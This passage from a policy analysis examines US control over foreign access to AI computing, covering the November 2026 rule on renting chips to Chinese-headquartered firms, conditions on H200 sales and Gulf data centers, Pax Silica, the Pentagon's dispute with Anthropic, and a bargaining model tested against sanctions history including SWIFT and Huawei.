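This gives Washington a way to influence non-American providers. It previously had little say over a Malaysian or Singaporean firm once the chips had arrived, but now the firm's supply of new chips depends on whom it serves.

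The rule appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, because it applies only to exports and to movements or changes of use abroad. A data center in Virginia could apparently still rent to a Chinese company. S. 3519 would close this gap by covering customers who reach the chips from another country. But a Chinese company might hesitate to rent in Virginia, because American authorities could obtain its records and stop the service much more easily there.

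Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users see, are exempt because BIS does not consider them a comparable threat. ByteDance and Alibaba both depend on such systems. The same chips can train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption needs a way to tell what its customer is running. The power and network readings that providers collect might help, but they give only a rough indication of the workload.

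### Licenses for five more countries

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS considers these countries especially likely to pass chips on to others. An earlier draft also listed Norway and South Africa, according to Hwang. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

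Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. Amazon can therefore bring chips to its data centers in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian company that wants the same chips for Malaysian customers must apply. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so Amazon would still need a license for chips it intended to rent in large numbers to Alibaba.

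This difference in treatment will probably shift business toward American cloud companies in all five countries, including Malaysia and Thailand, where Chinese hyperscalers built first. If American companies gain market share there, Washington will be able to monitor or cut off more customers directly. BIS gives the risk of diversion as its reason, and the exemption would make sense for that reason alone, because American companies are easier to punish.

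### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

BIS defines "significant" computing as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The limit is then:

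12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score more than twice as high, so 300 or so of them reach the limit. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. At 40 percent of peak speed, the share assumed earlier for the Paris developer, 760 H100s would perform:

760 × (0.99 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations

That is close to 10²⁵, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The table shows how long several training runs would take on this many chips. The GPT-3 figure comes from OpenAI's paper on the model, and the DeepSeek-V3 figure from DeepSeek's technical report.

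| Training run | Compute | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020 | 3 × 10²³ operations | 12 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of December 2024 | 2.8 million chip-hours | 5 months |
| The EU's threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | 13 months |
| The Paris developer's run | 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 5 years |
| The starting point in Biden's AI order | 10²⁶ operations | More than 10 years |

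DeepSeek-V3 was trained on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, which calculates as fast but has slower connections between chips. The model was among the best openly available when it came out, and a Chinese developer could train one of that size under the limit without a license. But DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million chip-hours covers only the final run, and a lab with 760 chips would also have to run its earlier experiments on those chips.

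A developer could also use these chips to adapt an existing open-weight model, which often takes days, or to run a product with a modest number of users. But it could not serve a popular chatbot or train a model on the scale of the Paris run within a useful time. The limit therefore mostly affects large companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. As developers learn to train better models with less compute, a fixed limit will gradually allow more capable ones.

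The rule is less clear about whose computing counts toward the limit. In its introduction, BIS refers to supplying "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters, while Morrison Foerster describes a total for "companies". If BIS counts each customer separately, a data center operator could rent 700 chips to each of ten Chinese startups. If BIS adds the customers' chips together, the second startup would put the operator over the limit.

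### Splitting sites and hiding customers

The limit applies to a single data center or to a group of linked ones. Data centers count as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators and have 7,000 in total without any operator exceeding the limit.

This would help the company run ten sets of experiments at once, or answer users' questions from ten places. It would gain nothing by passing one training run from site to site, since only 700 chips would work on it at any time, and the rule limits computing speed rather than total computation. To train one model on all 7,000 chips, the sites would have to keep exchanging results, which could make them count as linked data centers.

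Training methods that let distant sites exchange results only occasionally would make this harder to police. The customer could connect the sites over the internet with its own software, and each of the ten operators would see only ordinary traffic. The public comments are likely to address whether such sites are "linked". Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

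A customer can also hide its identity. The rule covers indirect access, so it still applies if the operator knows that ByteDance is renting through a Singaporean reseller. Under the export regulations, *knowledge* includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. BIS also expects sellers and data centers to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

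An operator that asks reasonable questions and receives convincing false answers has probably not broken the rule. A new company in Singapore with a local director and bank account may have Chinese backers who appear in no public register. A startup can also move its headquarters out of China while its Chinese founders keep running it from the new address. BIS could argue that the real headquarters never moved, but it would need evidence from inside the company.

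The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how much this system requires of sellers. American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion and that one of its executives, Alice Huang, helped broker them.

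These are still only suspicions, and sending the chips to China without a license would have been illegal anyway. But a seller with $12 billion at stake has little reason to look closely at a customer. The five-country requirement may therefore be more effective than the ban on serving Chinese companies. A seller must now apply to the government before sending chips to a company like Megaspeed, and the government can use its own intelligence to check the buyer. BIS already asks for something similar in its January 2026 rule on sales of H200 chips to China.

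BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and it lists import restrictions, new license requirements and a worse status under export law as possible responses. Malaysia has good reason to take this threat seriously because it sells a lot of electronics to the United States.

### Whether the department has the authority

BIS attached the license to the chips and so avoided claiming a general power over cloud services. Its power over chip exports is well established, and the regulations have long treated a change of use inside a foreign country as a transfer. The Wiley note concludes that the rule considerably narrows the old exemption for cloud computing without openly abolishing it.

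The new rule is legally weakest in its treatment of data centers that already had their chips. Their operators bought the chips lawfully and began renting them to Chinese companies when BIS was saying in published opinions that cloud computing was not subject to its rules. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of such past arrangements "significant but contestable" and advises operators to consider their risk of enforcement as well as their future sales.

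Critics of the Anthropic order asked why Congress was working on the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had the power the act would grant. A critic could ask the same about the November rule, but BIS has a better answer this time, because the order treated use of a model as an export, while the rule mainly restricts where chips may go. An operator in Malaysia that challenged BIS's authority in court would face the same obstacles as Legion, the company that sued over the Anthropic order. It would also need approval from the department it was suing whenever it wanted more chips.

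### Who pays for the rule

The rule's supporters consider the old law obviously inconsistent because the United States forbade Nvidia to sell its best chips to Alibaba while Alibaba used the same chips over the internet. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the old ones.

The first reactions suggest that the rule affects the companies it targets. On an earnings call that week, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule of the company's next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centers abroad. Both companies spoke within days of the announcement, and executives have reasons both to prepare investors for bad news and to avoid alarming them.

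The main strategic objection is that the rule sends customers to Chinese chip makers. Alibaba introduced a new AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, in September, and its capital spending rose 60 percent in the July-to-September quarter, to about $7.6 billion. A Chinese lab that cannot rent Nvidia chips abroad will buy more Chinese chips, and its engineers will write software for them. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, so in the short run most of the lost rentals will probably go unreplaced.

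The November rule follows only part of Heim and Egan's advice to keep foreign developers on American clouds. It uses the threat of a cutoff, which they wanted to preserve, but many of the affected rentals were with Asian operators whose records the US government could not easily get. BIS should learn a good deal about them from the license applications, at least when operators are honest enough to apply.

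Host countries bear costs from a dispute that is mostly not theirs. Shares in Malaysian data center companies dropped on November 17, with MN Holdings falling as much as 19 percent during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence of lasting damage, but Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the rule would reduce demand for AI computing in existing and planned data centers across Southeast Asia, with Malaysia especially exposed.

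Malaysia had begun to respond before the rule appeared. On November 12 its government said it was considering a law to oversee data centers and the use of powerful chips, according to *US Takes Aim at Southeast Asian Data Centers* (Park 2026), a Korean news report citing Reuters. Such a law could help convince Washington that Malaysia does not tolerate evasion. It would also give the government its own records of who uses the chips on its territory, which for now it would have to request from the operators.

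## Using access to extract concessions

If Malaysia passes its data center law partly to keep American chips coming, the United States will have changed another country's policy without cutting anyone off. Political scientists call this *compulsion*. It depends on the target's cooperation, whereas a cutoff takes effect whatever the target does. The economist Thomas Schelling, who called it "compellence" in *Arms and Influence* (1966), pointed out that such a threat needs a believable promise to end the pressure if the target complies, because otherwise the target has no reason to give in.

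### Conditions on sales of the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms a month later in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously refused licenses to send such chips to China by default. Since January 15, 2026, it has considered each application on its merits, provided the seller certifies that the deal meets a list of conditions.

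Some conditions concern who will use the chips. The buyer must screen its customers so that military and intelligence users and blacklisted companies cannot reach the chips over the internet. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the seller must also give BIS a list of the remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose parent company is headquartered there. Neither the buyer nor its customers may transfer a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. A Chinese cloud company that wants H200s must therefore disclose these customers to the US government, which no American subpoena could make it do.

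Other conditions protect American buyers. For any given chip, a seller may send China at most half as much computing power as it has delivered to American customers. If Nvidia had delivered 600,000 H200s in the United States, it could send at most 300,000 to China. The seller must also show that the Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take factory capacity from them.

An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the tests must take place in the United States. H200s are made in Taiwan, so this condition brings them through American customs on the way to China. The day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on such chips.

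BIS says it will check the seller's statements by any method it considers appropriate, but it has few ways to inspect a data center in China. If a buyer lies about its customers, the main penalty is that BIS can refuse the next license, which deters lying only while the buyer wants more American chips.

The Chinese government also set conditions. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese authorities had told customs agents to block H200s, and later that month that Beijing had approved some purchases. Beijing did not want its companies to depend on Nvidia, so the offer gave Washington less influence than it would have had over a country with no chip industry to protect.

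### The Gulf data centers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the H200 terms for every seller, but the American government negotiated the terms for data centers in the Gulf country by country. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration abandoned in 2025, would have given large data center operators that met set requirements a standing permission to import chips. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists some of these requirements, including ownership and staff checks and compliance with a cloud security standard that American agencies use for sensitive unclassified data.

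In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that the Emirates might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building there. In return, according to the White House, the Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to America's and to prevent American technology from being diverted. They also promised to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

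The chips came slowly. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department had approved the first licenses after the Emirates made concrete plans for the matching investment, but that none were for G42. In November the department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements.

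Unlike most countries, the Emirates had a great deal of money to offer. But G42's past use of Chinese equipment worried American officials, and the company agreed to remove it before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. The security terms address that worry, while an Emirati data center in Texas does nothing to stop chips from leaking out of Abu Dhabi.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group of countries that the United States launched in late 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI technology. Members share in joint investment projects, and Washington encourages them to coordinate their export controls. The news agency IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) also mentions $50 million in American aid and a platform, Pax Pass, meant to ease shipments of important AI products.

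The European Union joined Pax Silica on June 25, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). France had resisted and, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, had called the pact colonization. Supporters answered that Europe makes too few important chips and would do better to shape the rules from inside the pact.

According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, the Commission told member states beforehand that the declaration was not legally binding and that the EU would keep control of its own regulation and export controls. The Commission also said it understood an EU-US statement of August 2025 to guarantee Europe's access to advanced chips and that it would ask Washington to confirm this.

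Washington did not confirm it. Reiners writes that France dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls, for example on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. The EU avoided that obligation but received no promise of chips or models.

India did somewhat better, at least by its own account. S. Krishnan, the senior official who led its delegation to the Pax Silica summit that week, told the *South China Morning Post* that American officials had assured India that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'*). He described an understanding reached on the sidelines of the summit, and it would be hard to hold a future commerce secretary to it.

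Washington soon wanted more from the countries that had signed. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals used in chips, joined Pax Silica in June and then also joined a rival Chinese framework. In August, Reuters obtained a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 countries that had signed a related American statement on AI. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Pax Silica* that the draft told them to choose, without naming China: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing."

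Reuters could not establish when the State Department would send the letter, and the wording may have changed. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* reports that the United States and nine partners took a milder step in November, agreeing to set up five working groups on protecting sensitive technology. The agreement imposed no immediate trade restrictions.

### The G7's "trusted partners"

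When G7 leaders met in Evian, France, on June 15, 2026, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models had been offline for three days. Several delegations raised the shutdown with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the opening dinner, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026). They discussed a plan to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. Before the shutdown, Anthropic had given Mythos to organizations in more than 15 countries, so the allies were partly asking to get back access they had lost.

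They did not get an agreement at the summit. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) notes that leaders promised to share data and agree on common methods for evaluating models, and that President Macron expected progress on access within weeks. On June 26, Lutnick approved a list of trusted organizations for Mythos, but most were American.

Nobody outside the administration knows exactly how a company or country becomes trusted. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a program that gives selected companies access to the most advanced models before the public, and confusion about its rules. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in October that the government had not published its framework for releasing AI models, and that outsiders could not tell whether the framework stopped developers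 from sharing models with foreign governments.

A government cannot meet conditions for access if it has not seen them, a problem Britain had already run into. The US administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then changed its mind, according to a *Telegraph* report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

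### The Pentagon's demand on Anthropic

American officials have also pressured a domestic developer through the companies it does business with. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

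The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply the military, on the ground that Anthropic was essential to national security. Judge Rita Lin later observed that a company could hardly be both essential and a threat.

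Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced online that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

### Whether the ban could have reached the cloud companies

Amazon and Google, which supply most of Anthropic's computing power, are both defense contractors. They share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Microsoft and Oracle. Read literally, Hegseth's announcement would have barred Amazon and Google from renting any chips to Anthropic, which could not have run its models for long without their chips.

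Hegseth had no legal power to do this. The law he relied on, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets him exclude a risky supplier from sensitive national security systems, but not tell contractors whom they may deal with in the rest of their business. The government admitted in court that no statute authorized the ban and stopped defending it.

A ban without legal force can still frighten companies. Hegseth never withdrew the announcement, and Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by not renewing the contracts of companies that ignored it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

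Microsoft, Google and Amazon, the largest cloud companies, all said in early March that they would keep offering Claude to customers outside defense work. The Pentagon would struggle to replace companies that big, but a small cloud company with one military contract might have dropped Anthropic at once.

### The court rulings

The formal designations issued in early March were narrower than Hegseth's announcement. They kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including those that contractors build for it. Anthropic (2026) explains in a court brief that the Pentagon used two separate laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

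In California, Judge Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and the wider ban on March 26 and ruled against both on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the statute is aimed at hidden sabotage, not open arguments about contract terms.

The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the government on the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it declined to pause the designation under that law because it thought the military's control over its own technology during a war mattered more than financial harm to one company, as MeriTalk reported. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes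 the majority's conclusion that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. The ruling concerns the use of Claude in the department's systems, so Amazon and Google can still rent chips to Anthropic.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has overturned three major rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

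A foreign developer in the same position would have a much weaker case. It could not rely on the First Amendment, and Judge Lin wrote that the government can often designate foreign companies without warning because they lack a constitutional right to be heard. The developer could still argue that the ban on its cloud providers went beyond the statute, but meanwhile those providers would have to decide whether keeping one customer was worth a dispute with the Pentagon.

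The case also shows how hard it is to make the promise that Schelling thought a threat needed. In February Hegseth had offered Anthropic a way out if it accepted his terms. But to defend the designation in court, the government had to show a real security risk, so it argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If that were true, accepting the terms would not have removed the risk.

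### When a company sets the conditions

Cloud and model companies also cut off customers for violating their terms of service. In August 2025, *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a vast number of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers, largely in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

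Microsoft said it had reached this decision without looking at the customer's data. It relied on its own business records, which showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and which AI services it bought. Providers routinely hold this kind of information about AI developers.

There is no sign that the US government wanted this decision, which went against a close American ally. The pressure came from journalists and Microsoft employees, some of whom had protested for months. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data out within days of the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, which a US government order would also have covered.

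Anthropic's decision that same month was closer to government policy. It stopped selling to any company more than half owned by companies from countries where it does not offer its services, such as China, even if the customer was based elsewhere. No law required this. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such customers to share data with the intelligence services, and that the customers could use its models to help the Chinese military or train competing models. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

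Anthropic had publicly argued for stricter export controls, and its own rule imposed the kind of restriction it wanted the government to make law. The US government benefited from Anthropic's decision without having to write a rule or defend it in court. Fourteen months later, the government's November 2026 rule on rented chips covered some of the same customers because it also applied based on where a customer's parent company was headquartered.

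A company's decision is harder to call private when officials have threatened the company first. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce companies into punishing someone else's speech on the government's behalf. But a customer who loses a service rarely learns what officials said to the provider, and a foreign customer might not be able to rely on that ruling. Anthropic's undertakings after the June 2026 order are a mixed case, since the company had favored some of them for years but agreed to them while its models were banned.

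### Security conditions or leverage

Many people see nothing unusual in such conditions. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Countries that sell weapons have long made buyers promise not to resell them, and advanced chips also have military uses. On this view, a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere.

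Most of the American demands had a security purpose, but nearly all came with others that did not:

| Case | Demands that reduce the risk of misuse | Demands that gain something else |
|---|---|---|
| H200 sales to China | Screening customers, naming remote users, limits on passing on trained models | A 25 percent tariff, priority for American buyers |
| Gulf data centers | Safeguards against diversion, reporting | Matching investment in the United States |
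| Pax Silica | Coordinated export controls | Choosing the American framework over the Chinese one |
| The Pentagon and Anthropic | Assurance that a supplier will not interfere with military systems | Cutting Anthropic off from contractors' unrelated business |

Concern about misuse does little to explain the demands in the last column, which Washington could make only because the other side had few alternatives. The security demands can still be sincere. The Emirates' promise to prevent diversion is useful whether or not they also invest in American data centers. But the target cannot accept one kind of demand and refuse the other, because a single license or signature covers both.

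The conditions also tend to expand. Some countries signed a non-binding declaration in June, and the August draft then described signing as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". Reiners thinks Washington wants its allies to be loyal to American technology while reserving the right to use its dominance when convenient. If he is right, a government that meets today's conditions has little protection against new ones later.

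## Whether such pressure works

The US government won commitments from Anthropic and the United Arab Emirates, but China responded to the offer of H200 chips by setting its own conditions. Theories of economic sanctions explain such differences by comparing what the target would lose in a cutoff with what it must give up to avoid one.

### A model of the bargain

Suppose a home government threatens to cut off a country's access to compute unless that country changes a policy. Let *C* be what the cutoff would cost the target, *V* the value the target places on its policy, and *p* the chance, as the target sees it, that the home government will carry out the threat. A target that refuses can expect to lose *p* × *C*, while a target that yields loses *V* for certain. It should therefore yield when:

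*p* × *C* > *V*

If *C* is 100, *V* is 40 and *p* is 0.6, the expected loss from refusing is 60, which is more than *V*, so the target yields. But suppose the target delays and finds other suppliers, cutting its dependence by 15 percent each year.

| Years after the threat | *C* | *p* × *C* | Better choice for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | Yield |
| 1 | 85 | 51 | Yield |
| 2 | 72 | 43 | Yield |
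| 3 | 61 | 37 | Refuse |

By the third year, the target would yield only if it estimated *p* at more than 40 ÷ 61, or about 0.65. A government with shrinking leverage has a reason to use it early, and a target that expects this has a reason to start leaving sooner.

Carrying out the threat also hurts the home government, because its cloud companies lose a customer and the target may retaliate. Let *L* be this loss and *G* be what the government gains, such as slowing a rival or making its next threat more believable. If *L* is 25 and *G* is 15, the government would do better to back down. A target that knew both numbers would set *p* near zero and refuse.

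The target also has to believe that yielding will end the pressure, as Schelling pointed out. If it thinks there is a chance *q* of a cutoff even after it yields, it should yield only when (*p* − *q*) × *C* is greater than *V*. With the original numbers and a *q* of 0.25, the product is 35, so the target refuses. A home government that keeps adding conditions raises *q* and so weakens its threats.

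If both sides knew all these numbers and could divide the disputed policy however they liked, nobody would impose sanctions, because the target would give way at once or the sender would not bother to threaten. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) reviews several models that explain why sanctions happen anyway. Each side may hide how much it is willing to bear, neither may trust the other's promises, and some disputes leave no room for compromise.

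*Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner 1998) argues that both sides also consider future disputes. A country that gives in to a rival may be weaker in the next one, so *V* is higher than the policy alone would justify. An ally has less to fear from conceding. The United States should therefore find France easier to coerce than China, although it has more reason to try with China.

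### What the sanctions record shows

The best-known count of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), first published in 1985. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and called a result of 9 or more a success. The 1990 edition covered 115 cases since 1914 and found 40 successes, about a third. The success rate for sanctions imposed after 1973 was 24 percent.

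Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, checked the 40 successes and accepted only five. He concluded that military force had settled 18 of the others, and he found no evidence in eight that the target had made the concession demanded. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and he could not determine what caused the outcome in three. That leaves a success rate of about 4 percent across all the cases, including the failures.

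Pape's standard is strict because he wanted to know what sanctions achieve without force. Officials who use both may care only whether sanctions helped. Pape also excluded trade disputes, in which he thought economic pressure was routine and often useful. Many demands a government might attach to cloud access, such as matching investments or changes to digital rules, are closer to those made in trade disputes than to those in the wars and coups on his list.

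Both counts miss many successes, as the bargaining model would predict, because a list of imposed sanctions leaves out cases where the target gave in to a threat. Drezner found only five cases in the Hufbauer data that ended at the threat stage, and four of them were complete successes. He looked for better evidence in American disputes over trade barriers, labor standards and the environment, where the law requires officials to announce their threats. He counted a success only if the target carried out its promises.

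| Aim of the United States | Successes when it only threatened | Successes when it imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56 percent) | 5 of 15 (33 percent) |
| Better labor standards | 15 of 26 (58 percent) | 0 of 7 |
| Environmental protection | 35 of 38 (92 percent) | 20 of 38 (53 percent) |
| All three | 90 of 135 (67 percent) | 25 of 60 (42 percent) |

The difference in the bottom row is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the one for trade barriers alone could be. But all 195 cases are American, and few involved anything a government would risk much to protect. Drezner argues that the lower stakes should affect the overall success rate but not the advantage of threats. He also admits a bias that makes threats look more successful, since officials may never make the ones they expect to fail.

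A larger dataset gives him weaker support. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases drawn from news archives, of which 567 went no further than a threat and 845 led to sanctions. The success rate is 27 percent if only a target's partial or full surrender counts as success and every unresolved case counts as a failure. It rises to 56 percent if negotiated settlements also count as successes and unresolved cases are excluded.

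By the broader definition, threats succeeded in 262 cases (46 percent) and imposed sanctions in 314 (37 percent), a much smaller gap than Drezner's. Some later tests on these data found little support for the bargaining model's predictions once sanctions were in place.

News archives also miss private warnings, which are the kind a cloud company or a friendly government would most likely receive. The cases are not fully independent either. Each target counts as a separate case, so American threats to countries that had joined the International Criminal Court make up 71 of the 186 disputes outside trade between 2000 and 2005.

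In these data, sanctions by several countries succeeded 51 percent of the time by the strict definition, compared with 31 percent for sanctions by one country. The usual explanation is that a target sanctioned by one country can turn to suppliers elsewhere. The United States alone can cut a target off from about four-fifths of the cloud market, so it may need partners less than a country that stops selling wheat. But a demand also gains legitimacy when several countries make it, which the market share of American companies cannot provide.

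Narrow sanctions seem to succeed less often than broad ones. CNAS (2019), a Washington research group, puts the success rate at about 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions and 20 percent for most targeted ones, such as bans on luxury goods. Cutting off one AI developer would be a narrow sanction, though it would do more damage to the developer than a ban on luxury goods does to the officials it targets.

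### SWIFT

After 2001, the U.S. Treasury could get SWIFT's records without bargaining for them, because SWIFT kept a copy of its messages at a data center in the United States, where the Treasury could serve subpoenas. The people whose payments it traced did not know about this and so could not object. The arrangement became harder to maintain after *The New York Times* revealed it in June 2006.

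SWIFT then built a data center in Switzerland and, at the start of 2010, stopped storing messages between European countries on American soil. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement to continue the transfers, but a second took effect that August. It let the Treasury request data from Europe, and Europol, the EU's police agency, checked each request. The United States kept much of its access but now needed European consent. Surveillance of cloud customers could follow the same course. A government would have full access until someone published its orders, and would then have to negotiate for access.

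The exclusion of Iranian banks from SWIFT was coercion in the full sense, because the United States and Europe wanted limits on Iran's nuclear program. In February 2012 a US Senate committee approved a bill that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT, and in March the EU ordered the company to disconnect the banks that the EU had sanctioned. SWIFT dropped about 30 of them. Europe also stopped buying Iranian oil that summer, and Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half.

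Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear program in November 2013 and a full agreement in July 2015, and most of its banks returned to SWIFT early in 2016. CNAS calls the financial sanctions of those years a success. It is hard to say how much Iran's exclusion from SWIFT contributed, because the oil embargo and American penalties on foreign banks came at nearly the same time. The sanctioning governments also compromised by letting Iran keep enriching some uranium.

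In May 2018 President Trump left the agreement, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. That November SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again, over European objections. In the model's terms, *C* was as high as before, but Iran had learned that *q* was high too. Iran began to exceed the agreed limits in 2019, and the renewed pressure brought no new agreement during Trump's first term.

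Russia had more time to prepare. Western politicians talked of cutting it off from SWIFT after it seized Crimea in 2014, and the Russian central bank responded by building its own messaging system. The threat of sanctions did not prevent the full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The EU then had SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks in March and others, including the largest, Sberbank, in June.

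European governments at first exempted Gazprombank because their companies used it to pay for gas, so their own loss, *L*, limited the cutoff they were willing to order. Russia's economy shrank by between 1 and 2 percent in 2022 and grew the next year, and its army stayed in Ukraine. President Putin valued the war more than any plausible cost to Russia's banks.

Carrying out a failed threat can still be useful. T. Clifton Morgan, who led the work on the Threat and Imposition data, told The New York Times (2022) that enforcing sanctions can make future threats more credible. Enforcement raises the next target's estimate of *p* and also shows that target how Russia coped.

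### Huawei

The American controls on Huawei are the closest precedent for cutting an AI company off from computing, because they targeted a technology company through its suppliers. In May 2019 the Commerce Department required American companies to get a license to sell to Huawei, and Google stopped providing its apps for Huawei's new phones. Huawei kept buying chips from factories abroad until 2020, when the department extended the requirement to foreign-made chips that depend on American equipment or software. TSMC, which made Huawei's best chips, stopped supplying them that September.

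| Year | Huawei's revenue (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 859 |
| 2020 | 891 |
| 2021 | 637 |
| 2022 | 642 |
| 2023 | 704 |
| 2024 | 862 |
| 2025 | 881 |

Huawei's revenue still rose in 2020, when the company had stocks of chips to use up, and then fell 29 percent in a year. Part of that drop came from Huawei selling Honor, its cheaper phone brand, so that Honor could buy chips again. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. By 2025, revenue was within about 1 percent of its 2020 peak, according to Huawei (2026).

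Huawei's revenue alone overstates its recovery, because the company now has to develop much of what it used to buy. Its research spending rose from about 15 percent of revenue in 2019 to 22 percent in 2025. It reached 26 percent in the first half of 2026, when profit fell 36 percent from a year earlier even though revenue grew nearly 10 percent, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026). Higher component prices, which hurt every electronics maker that year, also reduced profit.

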